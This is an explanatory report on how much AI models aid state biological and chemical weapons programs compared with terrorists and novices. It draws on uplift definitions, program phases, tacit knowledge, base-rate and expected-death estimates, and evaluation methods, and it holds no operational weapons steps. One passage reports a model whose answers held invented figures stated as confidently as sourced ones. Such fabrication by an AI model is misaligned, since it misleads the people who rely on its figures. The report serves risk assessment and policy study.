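# How much AI helps state biological and chemical weapons programs compared with terrorists

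## What uplift means and how a state program differs from a terrorist group

Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic substances, and biological weapons with living organisms, viruses or the toxins that organisms make. Governments have built both kinds, usually in secret, and a few terrorist groups have tried to. According to *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025), about two dozen countries have run organized biological weapons programs since the start of the twentieth century, never more than ten at once. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its 189 member states (UN disarmament office, *Biological Weapons Convention*) to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids all of this for chemical weapons, along with using them or making military preparations to use them, and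 requires members to destroy the weapons and production plants they own (*CWC Treaty Article I*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

General-purpose AI models can now explain scientific papers, draft experimental plans and suggest why a laboratory procedure failed. Someone building a weapon could use the same help. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an open debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make people with expertise more efficient or mainly enable novices, meaning people with at most a basic technical education and no practice in the field. Other analysts, including Cross and Carus, stress that a weapons program needs organization and experience whatever software it has. Bengio and colleagues note that data on how states use AI is often classified, which adds to the uncertainty.

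### Uplift, substitution and acceleration

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than with the other help it could get. A model that accurately recites a textbook therefore gives no uplift to a person who owns the textbook and can read it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, count only what a user gains over search engines, open documents and ordinary software. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, use a similar baseline of public tools, and their definition specifies a non-expert user.

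Web search is a suitable baseline for a small terrorist cell but not for a government laboratory, whose staff can also draw on experienced colleagues, contractors, and old internal test reports. A model may be much more useful than a search engine and still add little there. A trial that compares AI users with web users therefore measures uplift only for people who would otherwise rely on the web. Measuring uplift for a state program requires a second trial with a different baseline.

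"Uplift" has no single agreed definition. RAND researchers apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, has used it to mean the change from one model version to the next. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects these and other conflicting definitions. It also notes that "uplift" presumes improvement, whereas a trial may find no effect or a harmful one. For example, uplift is negative if a confident wrong answer delays a novice by two months.

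*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines uplift as both doing complex research tasks faster and doing them with less need for human expertise. The first is acceleration, in which AI lets people who already have the expertise work faster or more widely. The second is substitution, in which AI supplies expertise that the user lacks. For example, AI substitutes for expertise when a student asks a model to interpret a measurement they cannot interpret, and it accelerates work when a chemist who could interpret four hundred measurements gives them to a model instead.

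State programs can also benefit from substitution. Chan and colleagues observe that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their own knowledge, so even someone with a doctorate may get this kind of uplift. A program may also have plenty of competent scientists but lack the one outstanding specialist its project needs. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model can replace such specialists, while its CB-1 threshold concerns help to people with basic technical training. Which kind of uplift AI provides therefore depends more on the task than on the person. Gupta and colleagues draw a related distinction between "generative" uplift, where the model helps someone write a plan from nothing, and "revisionist" uplift, where it improves an existing plan. A working program would mostly want revisionist uplift, although every planner in their study was a non-expert.

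### The phases of a program

A weapon is the product of several kinds of work, and AI need not help equally with all of them. In broad outline the phases are:

- Research: deciding what to pursue and showing in a laboratory that it is possible.
- Production: moving from laboratory amounts to useful ones, a step known as scale-up.
- Weaponization: keeping the product usable through storage and handling (stabilization) and joining it to a means of delivery.
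- Testing: finding out how reliably the weapon performs as intended.
- Military adoption: writing doctrine, training units and fitting the weapon into the routines of an armed force.

States tend to run several of these phases at once. Countries rarely produce an agent without developing a delivery system at the same time (US National Defense University Press, 2018), whereas for non-state groups delivery is often a further hurdle with its own technical and financial demands. Outsiders tend to forget the adoption phase, in which a new weapon becomes an ordinary one. By mid-1918, for example, some artillery units on both sides of the Western Front were firing as much gas shell as high explosive (University of Bradford, *Lecture No 6*, 2024). Many programs never reached adoption. *A Verification and Transparency Concept for Technology Transfers under the BTWC* (Zanders, 2004) attributes this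 partly to the difficulty of producing and storing chemical and biological weapons and the burden they place on the troops who must use them, along with legal and moral resistance.

A group planning a single attack can skip adoption and most of the testing, but it then has little idea whether its weapon will work. For any actor, the bottleneck is the step or shortage that limits how fast or how far the effort can go. Help with anything else may not change the outcome.

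### The two kinds of actor compared

An established state program is a government weapons effort that already has trained staff, facilities and a budget. It differs from a typical terrorist group in most of what money and legal status can provide.

| | Established state program | Typical terrorist group |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Trained scientists and engineers, with successors when they leave | Few specialists or none; the effort may rest on one recruit |
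| Money | A government budget, often a hidden one | What the group can raise, in competition with simpler attacks |
| Facilities | Government laboratories, test sites and suppliers | Improvised or rented space |
| Time | Years, sometimes decades | Until arrest, attack or loss of interest |
| Tolerance of failure | A failed project costs money and careers | One accident or failed attack can expose everyone |
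| Legal cover | Biodefense, medical and industrial research | None, unless a front organization provides some |
| Secrecy | From foreign intelligence and inspectors | From the police of the country where it works |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) offers a finer scale that grades an actor separately on skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The top grade for organization goes to an institution of a hundred or more people that would keep its knowledge if any one of them left. A group of roughly four to twelve people under an informal leader falls near the bottom. Separate grades make it possible to describe actors who are strong in one area and weak in another, such as a small extremist cell with hardly any money but a good deal of scientific knowledge.

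Such awkward cases are also common among states. Cross and Carus found that most state biological programs had fewer than a hundred staff and never possessed an effective weapon, so the typical state program would have too few staff for Zhang's top grade. The Soviet program, with tens of thousands of employees over more than six decades, was an anomaly. Most programs since the Second World War have belonged to intelligence and security services interested in assassination. Any estimate of how much AI would help "a state" therefore depends heavily on whether it assumes a program the size of the Soviet Union's or one with forty staff.

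Some terrorist groups did have scientists. In Afghanistan, al-Qaeda built laboratories, trained operatives in chemical and biological warfare and recruited people with scientific credentials (Harmouch 2026, *The Washington Quarterly*). Some militants also had religious permission from a Saudi cleric, whose fatwa of May 2003 allowed the use of such weapons against American civilians (Bergen 2026, *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*). It was harder for them to find time to work undisturbed. When al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq built bombs with chlorine, American forces killed or captured many of the people deploying them. The CIA officer who ran operations against the network told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that the blast was killing the victims and that nobody was dying from the chlorine.

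A state also has to hide its weapons program, but the people looking for it are farther away, and its own police are on its side. Nearly every country now does some biodefense and biotechnology work, and another NDU Press paper argues that this activity creates "noise" in which a covert program is hard to pick out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, considers controls on materials or knowledge unlikely to stop a determined government for the same reason. The same controls are a greater obstacle to a buyer with no plausible employer, and an AI model cannot serve as that employer, though it might replace an adviser.

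### Tacit knowledge

Staff matter partly because they have tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and from colleagues and that is hard to write down. A list of qualifications does not capture it. The sociologist Harry Collins gave a good example from physics in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001).

A sapphire crystal rings when it vibrates, and a number called Q expresses how slowly the ringing dies away. For about twenty years a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. Laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them and fell far short. In principle they only had to hang the crystal in a loop of thread, make it vibrate in a vacuum and time the decay, but it took skill to hang it so that almost no energy escaped into the thread. In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow,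 and soon afterwards one of the Russians spent a week in Glasgow, but they still got no high reading. The Glasgow group then tried twenty suspensions over three weeks on a crystal he had left behind, until he checked his notebooks and found that it was a poorer specimen than he had told them. They succeeded in June 1999, after another week working with him in the lab. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

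Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, which he divides into kinds. Some of it is merely unpublished, such as a trick the journal had no room for or a detail the Moscow team did not realize outsiders needed. Some has to be shown or felt, and some passes from one person to another without either noticing. An AI model might well supply the unpublished detail if enough people have discussed it somewhere, but it is much less clear that it could supply the feel of the thread. Bengio and colleagues think AI systems can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge.

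The staff of an established program already have such skill and pass it on by working together. A new group must recruit people who have it or learn it through failed attempts. Knowing that the work can be done is also an advantage. One physicist told Collins that building a certain laser took so much patience that nobody would persist without knowing that it could work. A laboratory that has succeeded before is more likely to keep going through a bad year than a terrorist cell that has never succeeded.

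### Why the measure decides who gains more

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice group has a 1% chance of producing a working weapon without AI and a 3% chance with it, while a state program has a 50% chance without AI and a 65% chance with it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice group | 1% | 3% | 3.0 | 2 points |
| State program | 50% | 65% | 1.3 | 15 points |

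The novices gain more than twice as much as the program if uplift is measured as a ratio, but the program gains more than seven times as much if it is measured as a difference. Both results are correct, and further experiments would not settle who gains more, because the ratio and the difference measure different things. The group's low starting figure is at least consistent with history. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in a passage quoted in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), describes repeated biological attempts by non-state actors "with limited success".

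Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio as the main measure because it is easy to read and allows comparison between unlike tasks. For a user who could do nothing before, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This is sensible for novices, but the ratio has a low ceiling for states that are already likely to succeed. A program that starts with a 50% chance of success can never score above 2, even if AI makes success certain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that studies should be large enough to detect a ratio of 5, which no actor whose chance of success already exceeds 20% could reach. A safety test based on the ratio alone would therefore miss established programs.

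The difference in success probability doesn't account for the number of actors. Eight novice groups gaining 2 percentage points each add slightly more expected successes than one state program gaining 15. If the program's weapon would do ten times the harm, it would take 75 groups to match the program's added expected harm. Chan and colleagues make a similar point qualitatively, writing that states may receive less relative uplift but that even modest improvements to their capabilities have greater absolute significance. The expectation that states receive less relative uplift may not always hold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the same success ratio to simulated cyberattacks and found no strong link between how capable an attacker was and how much AI multiplied its chances.

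The chance of success is a poor measure of uplift for an actor that would probably succeed anyway. AI might raise a well-funded program's chance only from 90% to 92%, yet let it finish in four years instead of six, or with forty specialists instead of sixty. Speeding up one task shortens the whole program only if other work was waiting for it. A smaller staff is worth more to a state than the saved salaries, because every employee is a possible defector and, as Cross and Carus point out, intelligence services find small programs especially hard to detect.

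The program might instead use AI's help to pursue a harder goal. Suppose it gives up a familiar weapon that it had a 65% chance of completing and uses AI to attempt a more dangerous one that it has a 40% chance of completing. AI has then made the program worse as measured by its chance of success.

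## The view that AI helps novices most

On this view, AI helps most when people have no other source of expertise. A government that wants a weapon can hire people who know how to build one, train more and bring in consultants when they get stuck. An AI model that explains the field to these people mostly repeats what they already know. A novice usually doesn't know any specialists and would risk arrest by asking one for help with a weapon.

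In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research nonprofit GovAI, Righetti (2025) likewise argues that near-future AI may not change much for actors who are already likely to succeed. He cites an assessment by twelve experts, who gave novices a 0–5% chance of making a dangerous virus and highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance, which leaves novices far more room to improve. He also cites a 2016 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which concluded that states often have the ability already.

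Harvard's Belfer Center likewise reports that capabilities once limited to state programs are increasingly available to new actors, although it attributes this to cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation as well as AI. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific training already write better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they have access to a frontier model.

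A novice who has a plan may still lack laboratory skill, which *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes as one of the main barriers for novices. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak doubt that this barrier is high enough to rely on, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. The case for novice uplift requires work that novices can do with AI but not without it. Neither extreme fits, because AI advice won't be enough if the work is as hard as the first group thinks, and novices don't need AI if online courses are enough.

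### The base-rate argument

Novices also greatly outnumber specialists. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, one of whom will eventually use an easy way to kill millions. A small gain for each novice could outweigh a large gain for a few experts.

A reader illustrated this with numbers in a comment on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post arguing that AI's help to experts matters more than its help to novices. If one person in a million would kill millions given the opportunity, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 who have biology PhDs.

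That makes 1,500 willing novices for every willing expert. If AI took the experts from certain failure to certain success, it would add 0.2 expected successes. Raising each novice's chance of success by 0.07 percentage points would add slightly more.

The example assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to intend harm. Righetti thinks a biologist with a doctorate and laboratory training is about ten times as likely to try as someone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, partly because people attempt what they expect to manage. The forum post's author replied with two examples of experts who had intent: the graduates who led the biological work of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the senior Army biodefense researcher who probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A tenfold difference would cut the ratio from 1,500 to 150, which would still leave novices far ahead.

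Few of the 300 willing people would make a serious attempt in a given year. Righetti estimates that 300 million people would make between three and nine serious attempts a year, counting only those that last at least a month. He estimates that only 16% of the people who put in a month would still be working after six months, and 8% after a year. Yet forecasts he collected imply that about 85% of the successes among science graduates would come from people who worked for at least six months. Unless AI made the work much faster, most novices would therefore give up before it helped them succeed.

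This view also assumes that a small gain is possible, which is false if novices still face a bottleneck they cannot pass. *Who Should We Fear More* models biological risk as a chain of steps and finds that the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

As an invented example, suppose an expert has a 90% chance of passing each step of an attack and a novice has a 30% chance. The expert is then three times as likely to pass one step, 729 times as likely to pass six and 2,187 times as likely to pass seven. If there are 1,500 willing novices for every willing expert, novices are the likelier source of attacks that take up to six steps, and experts are the likelier source of longer ones. If AI raises the novice's chance to 45% per step, novices remain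 the likelier source for up to ten steps. The base-rate argument is therefore strongest for simple attacks, and AI could extend it to more complicated ones.

It also matters why biological terrorism has been so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, another forum post, attributes this mostly to technological limits and argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. This suggests that few people want to carry one out, even among those with the skill. But people who finish a doctorate usually have a career to lose, so their restraint may be weak evidence about everyone else.

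### The argument from restraint

A state that can build a weapon may still decide not to use it, because an enemy could strike back at its territory, economy and leaders, and a contagious disease could spread to its own population. Someone who wants to die in the attack, or who welcomes mass death, has much less reason to hold back.

The RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, drew a similar distinction in an August 2026 report. It sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose AI and life science are close to America's. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND found that state programs are hard to block but easier to deter, while ideologically driven groups are easier to disrupt but hard to deter. If so, the same increase in capability is more dangerous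 when such a group gains it than when a state does.

Terrorist groups show some restraint too. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists toward chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. A contagious weapon might have killed people they considered their own. The argument from restraint applies best to lone attackers, who have fewer such people to protect but also the least capacity to build such weapons.

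For states, the argument works best for the events that RAND studied, which would be at least roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Hardly any government could expect to benefit from such an event. The argument is weaker for smaller and more deniable uses, such as assassination. Rhodesia's chemical and biological program, for example, killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents, such as the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union.

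Restraint affects how likely an actor is to use a weapon, not how much AI helps to build it. A state could therefore get more help from AI than a terrorist does and still add less to the expected number of deaths.

### The GovAI estimate

Righetti tried to estimate that number for what he calls lone wolves: individuals, or groups of up to five people, who take no direction from a terrorist organization or a state. He considered only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. His model multiplies six quantities:

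1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money;
2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
3. the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles such as detection;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which he puts at 20%;
6. the deaths if it does, which he puts at 2.5 million.

He then asked what would change if future AI passed two tests. In one, a randomized trial would find that AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. In the other, expert judges would rate such graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates with and without AI. The last row is calculated from those estimates and rounded to the nearest 5%.

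| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means, worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of expected attacks | 75% → 20% | 20% → 60% | 5% → 20% |

Without AI, the trained biologists account for most of the risk despite their small numbers. With AI, most of the risk comes from people without such training, who account for nearly nine-tenths of the increase. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02–1.4%) to about 1% (0.15–13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146–35,000) to 14,000 (1,200–305,000). If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, expected deaths would be about 52,000 a year (4,000–985,000).

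Nearly half of the increase in the chance of an epidemic depends on Righetti's assumption that better odds of success would tempt more people to try. He doubled the share of non-PhDs who would make an attempt. With that share unchanged, his central figures give an annual chance of about 0.7% instead of 1%. A laboratory trial could test his assumption about skill, but it couldn't test whether more people would try.

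Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Across all eleven, the median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and median expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Among the six experts alone, median expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase one-sixth the size of Righetti's. The reviewers disagreed widely, and for some inputs one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before answering, so their broad agreement with him is weaker evidence than it would have been if they had made their estimates independently.

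Righetti's model leaves out states, so it can't show that novices gain more than states do. He chose to model lone attackers partly because they are among the least able today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. He says state programs need a separate analysis.

### What a count of people leaves out

In the forum example, an expert is dangerous only if they are the one person in a million who wants mass death. A government can recruit ordinary scientists with a salary, an appeal to patriotism or a threat. If a program hired a hundred of the 200,000 biologists, it would have 500 times as many experts as the 0.2 malicious biologists in the example. Counting malicious individuals would leave out the program, or at most include it as one actor.

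The argument also assumes that a state can hire all the expertise it needs for free. Righetti cites estimates that biological weapons programs cost South Africa $30 million, Iraq $80 million, the United States $700 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. Even a state with enough money may not be able to find the right specialists, persuade them to work in secret and keep them. If AI could replace even a few such people, a state would gain expertise it could not simply have bought. A terrorist group can also have the money to hire specialists. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

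The high success rates for skilled people also cover only one part of the work, making a virus in a laboratory. A state with little room to improve at that may still be stuck on scale-up, stabilization or reliability, and could gain much from help with those problems.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed said they worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson write that AI companies' focus on the lone virus terrorist leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined" (quoted by Mauroni in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*). The forum post adds that by the time a model can guide a complete novice through the work, models will already have been helping people with partial expertise for a long time.

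## The view that AI helps trained teams most

Expertise can also make AI more useful. A trained team asks more precise questions, catches more wrong answers and has a laboratory in which to test the rest. A novice may receive the same text and be unable to use it. On this view, the people with the most expertise gain the most from AI.

### Four levels of user

Chan and colleagues describe how AI's contribution changes with the user's training.

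| User | What AI mainly adds |
|---|---|
| Beginner | Easier access to information, with little practical skill to apply it |
| Person with basic university training in biology | Possibly more than a beginner gets, because this user can ask precise questions and judge the answers |
| Expert in an adjacent field | A bridge across gaps between disciplines |
| Expert in the field itself | Speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, more than new competence |

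People with a middle level of expertise may gain the most new ability from AI, since they know enough to use its answers and still have a lot to learn. Many of a state program's scientists would be in this group for part of their work, such as a virologist faced with an engineering problem. This is a reasoned proposal, and no single trial has compared all four levels of expertise.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that language models mainly make existing capabilities available to more people. But the people he thinks a model might have helped in the past were trained scientists. Aum Shinrikyo's lead biologist had a doctorate in virology but may have misunderstood a basic point about bacterial toxins, and al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a microbiologist who specialized in food production. Sandbrink's other example is the staff of Iraq's state program.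 All of them might have used a model to fill gaps in subjects close to their own expertise.

### Asking and checking

A model's test scores may reflect its value to experts better than its value to novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a large laboratory trial, notes that experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks and use technical terms. Someone who cannot phrase a question that way may get a worse answer. The paper suggests that this could explain why the novices in the trial gained little while trained researchers have worked faster with AI "co-scientists".

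*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were evidently not using the models as well as they could. This doesn't prove that experts would do better, because an expert can also overrule a correct answer. If models keep improving, the user's judgment may matter less.

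For now, users have to catch AI's mistakes. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5 model in 2026, chemists found that its answers contained invented figures, stated as confidently as sourced ones. They therefore had to recalculate the figures themselves, which a novice usually can't do.

Even specialists do not always know better than the model. Chan and colleagues cite a virology test in which the leading model answered 43.8% of troubleshooting questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly within their own specialties. A virologist who disagreed with that model would often have been wrong. The surest way to settle such a disagreement is an experiment, which requires a laboratory.

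### The means to act on an answer

An invented example shows how much the laboratory work matters. Suppose a project requires eight correct decisions and then difficult laboratory work, which a novice has a 2% chance of completing and an expert has a 60% chance. Without a model, the novice gets each decision right 50% of the time and the expert 95%. The model gets each decision right 90% of the time. The novice follows it blindly and so is also right 90% of the time, while the expert corrects four out of five of its errors and is right 98% of the time.

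| | All decisions right, without AI → with AI | Laboratory work succeeds | Whole project succeeds, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.4% → 43% | 2% | 0.01% → 0.9% |
| Expert | 66% → 85% | 60% | 40% → 51% |

The model improves the novice's decisions much more than the expert's. But good decisions are worth little to someone who can't carry them out, so the novice's overall chance rises by less than 1 percentage point and the expert's by 11. (The novice's gain is still far larger as a ratio.)

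The result depends on the assumption that AI doesn't help with the laboratory work. If AI also raised the novice's chance of completing that work from 2% to 30%, the novice's overall chance would rise by about 13 percentage points, slightly more than the expert's. Chan and colleagues describe systems in which AI already directs laboratory robots, although institutions can obtain such equipment more easily than novices can.

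Sandbrink's account of tacit knowledge gives a reason to expect AI to help more with decisions than with hands-on work. He expects AI assistants to do little for physical skill, but they could supply some of the adjustments that people rarely write down and some "communal" knowledge, which comes from combining several areas of expertise.

Trained scientists already have the physical skill but, at least outside their own specialties, mostly lack the other two kinds. Novices lack all three. If Sandbrink is right, AI is better at filling the gaps scientists have than at supplying physical skill.

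The same pattern has appeared in conventional weapons work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that engineers used its Claude models to write software for weapons hardware they already understood and had access to.

### Breadth and harder goals

A weapons program needs biologists or chemists, engineers, physicians and people who understand military requirements. Few people know more than one of these fields well. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says language models have a breadth of knowledge across the subdisciplines of biology that human experts struggle to match. An expert can use that breadth to learn enough of a colleague's field to see why two parts of a project do not fit together, while a novice does not know any part of the project well enough to build on.

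AI could also increase the harm that trained teams are able to cause. Sandbrink distinguishes language models from biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological agents. He expects language models to lower the barriers to misuse, and design tools to increase the worst harm that the most capable actors could cause. Using a design tool this way would still take considerable skill, time and resources.

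By making more effective weapons possible, AI might lead more states to want a biological weapons program, as well as helping those that already have one. Sandbrink notes that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and could harm friendly troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons, probably because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. A more predictable weapon would remove some of these objections, though not the fear of retaliation.

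This part of the case mostly concerns the future. Sandbrink described the risks as largely speculative in 2023, when design tools could make only proteins with fairly simple, single functions. Researchers have since used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses were viable. But Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. They also stress that designing a sequence, building a viable organism and giving it harmful properties are separate achievements. Moving from one to the next takes repeated experiments, which again favors people with laboratories.

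The two kinds of tool are also becoming less distinct. Developers are adding chat interfaces to design software so that people without specialist training can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) finds little research on how much more accessible this makes the tools, and says it is unclear how this affects the risk from novices and from experts. If the interfaces work well, experts could lose some of their advantage.

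### Expert uplift as an early sign

If experts can get useful work out of a weaker model than novices can, AI should help experts first. Suppose the invented project becomes worrying once someone has an 80% chance of getting all eight decisions right. The expert reaches 80% with a model that is right 90% of the time, while the novice needs one that is right about 97% of the time. A company that waited for novices to succeed in a trial would therefore discover the capability only after experts could already use it.

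Experts won't necessarily benefit from AI before novices do. When a task is already easy for experts, they have nothing to gain from AI, so novices will improve first. Experts may also gain because they have equipment and colleagues that novices will never have, in which case novices might not gain at all. A trial with experts can show that a model's help is valuable to someone, but not how long novices will take to catch up. This hardly matters for a state program, because its staff are experts and any help AI gives them is already a concern.

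### Why most research is about novices

People who hold this view criticize researchers for focusing on the wrong users. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its evaluations focused on non-experts, partly on the advice of biodefense specialists, though it said this was far from the only scenario that mattered. Its safeguards at the time were also mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons.

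Cost is one reason to test novices rather than experts. Novices are easy to find and have roughly the same level of skill. Experts are scarce and expensive, and a scientist three years past a doctorate may work very differently from one with twenty years in the field. This variation makes small trials of experts uninformative. The number of participants a trial needs grows with the square of the variation between them, so if experts' times on a task vary three times as much as novices' times, a trial needs nine times as many experts to detect the same average time saving.

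Researchers could reduce this problem by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and comparing that person's two results. But it is hard to find two equally difficult tasks, and what people learn from the first may help them with the second. A trial would also have to measure time or quality as well as success.

Gupta and colleagues cite RAND's warning that such trials face problems with recruitment, realism and statistical power. They also cite the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's point that having people frequently probe models for dangerous capabilities takes many resources. The alternative is to ask a few specialists for their judgment. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes Anthropic for depending too heavily on subjective and time-intensive evaluations by a small number of experts. The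 evidence on expert uplift is therefore thin, so this view is harder to confirm or refute than the case for novices.

### Does a well-staffed state gain only convenience?

A skeptic might reply that AI only helps a state with enough specialists finish its reading and reports sooner, and doesn't make its weapon more likely to work. *Who Should We Fear More* gives this objection some support. In its model, when the steps towards an attack differ in difficulty, the hardest step is the main limit on an actor.

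But the same finding shows how a large program could gain a great deal from AI. A hundred competent scientists may all be held up by one problem that none of them knows how to solve. A program needs enough specialists of every kind, and even a large one may not have them. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold rests on a similar premise, that scarce human expertise is currently the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons.

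An ordinary company that lacks some piece of knowledge can call a professor or hire a consultant, but a secret program takes a risk every time it describes its problem to an outsider. The best person to ask may be a foreigner or may refuse to help. Sandbrink notes that secrecy also made large teams hard to coordinate in the Soviet and Iraqi programs, and most researchers at Biopreparat, a Soviet organization that developed biological weapons, did not know what their work was for. People who don't know a project's purpose can't easily offer the knowledge it lacks.

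A team can use a model as a consultant without recruiting anyone or explaining the project's purpose. The model's answers may also include a consideration that the team didn't know to ask about, which Sandbrink counts as an advantage of language models over search engines. Using a model run by a company is less secret, since Anthropic learned of several state-linked research projects from users' conversations with Claude. A government that ran a model on its own computers would avoid that exposure.

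How much AI helps a trained team depends on which specialist the team lacks. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons but could not replace most world-class expertise. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, could not replace rare experts either. Models are better suited to filling ordinary gaps, as in a forty-person program that has good microbiologists but nobody who understands production. Such a program could train or recruit someone instead, but that might take years and would let another person into the secret. A program the size of the Soviet Union's would more often employ that person already, so a model would have to match a handful of the world's best specialists to add an ability the program could not get elsewhere.

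## The view that organisation and practice limit both

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, and Kathleen Vogel, of Arizona State University, argue that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, stable teams and good management, all of which are harder to get than information. Finding a missing specialist does not help a program whose specialists cannot work together. If the two scholars are right, an AI model that supplies better information changes little for states or terrorists.

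Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made this argument in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, for which she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In excerpts from the Effective Altruism Forum post *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she writes that the hard part is using materials, documents and equipment, not acquiring them. She thinks analysts miss this because they reason from nuclear weapons, where scarce material is the first great obstacle.

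Experts can also forget how much they know. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview, she recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he kept thinking of things the group would have to know, and he eventually admitted that it was not so simple. This is a good reason to distrust an expert's first answer, but it is weaker evidence of how hard the work is, because almost any project sounds harder once someone has listed everything it involves.

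### How groups hold skill and lose it

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, sorts tacit knowledge by who holds it. Personal knowledge belongs to one scientist or technician, who may not be aware of having it. Communal knowledge belongs to a team, and no member has all of it. Another kind is found in an organization's habits, including how it divides work and whether people in different departments talk to each other.

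In a vaccine factory, for example, an operator may know which noises indicate a problem, and an engineer may know which of that operator's complaints to take seriously. If either of them leaves, the factory loses a way to detect problems that isn't described in any manual.

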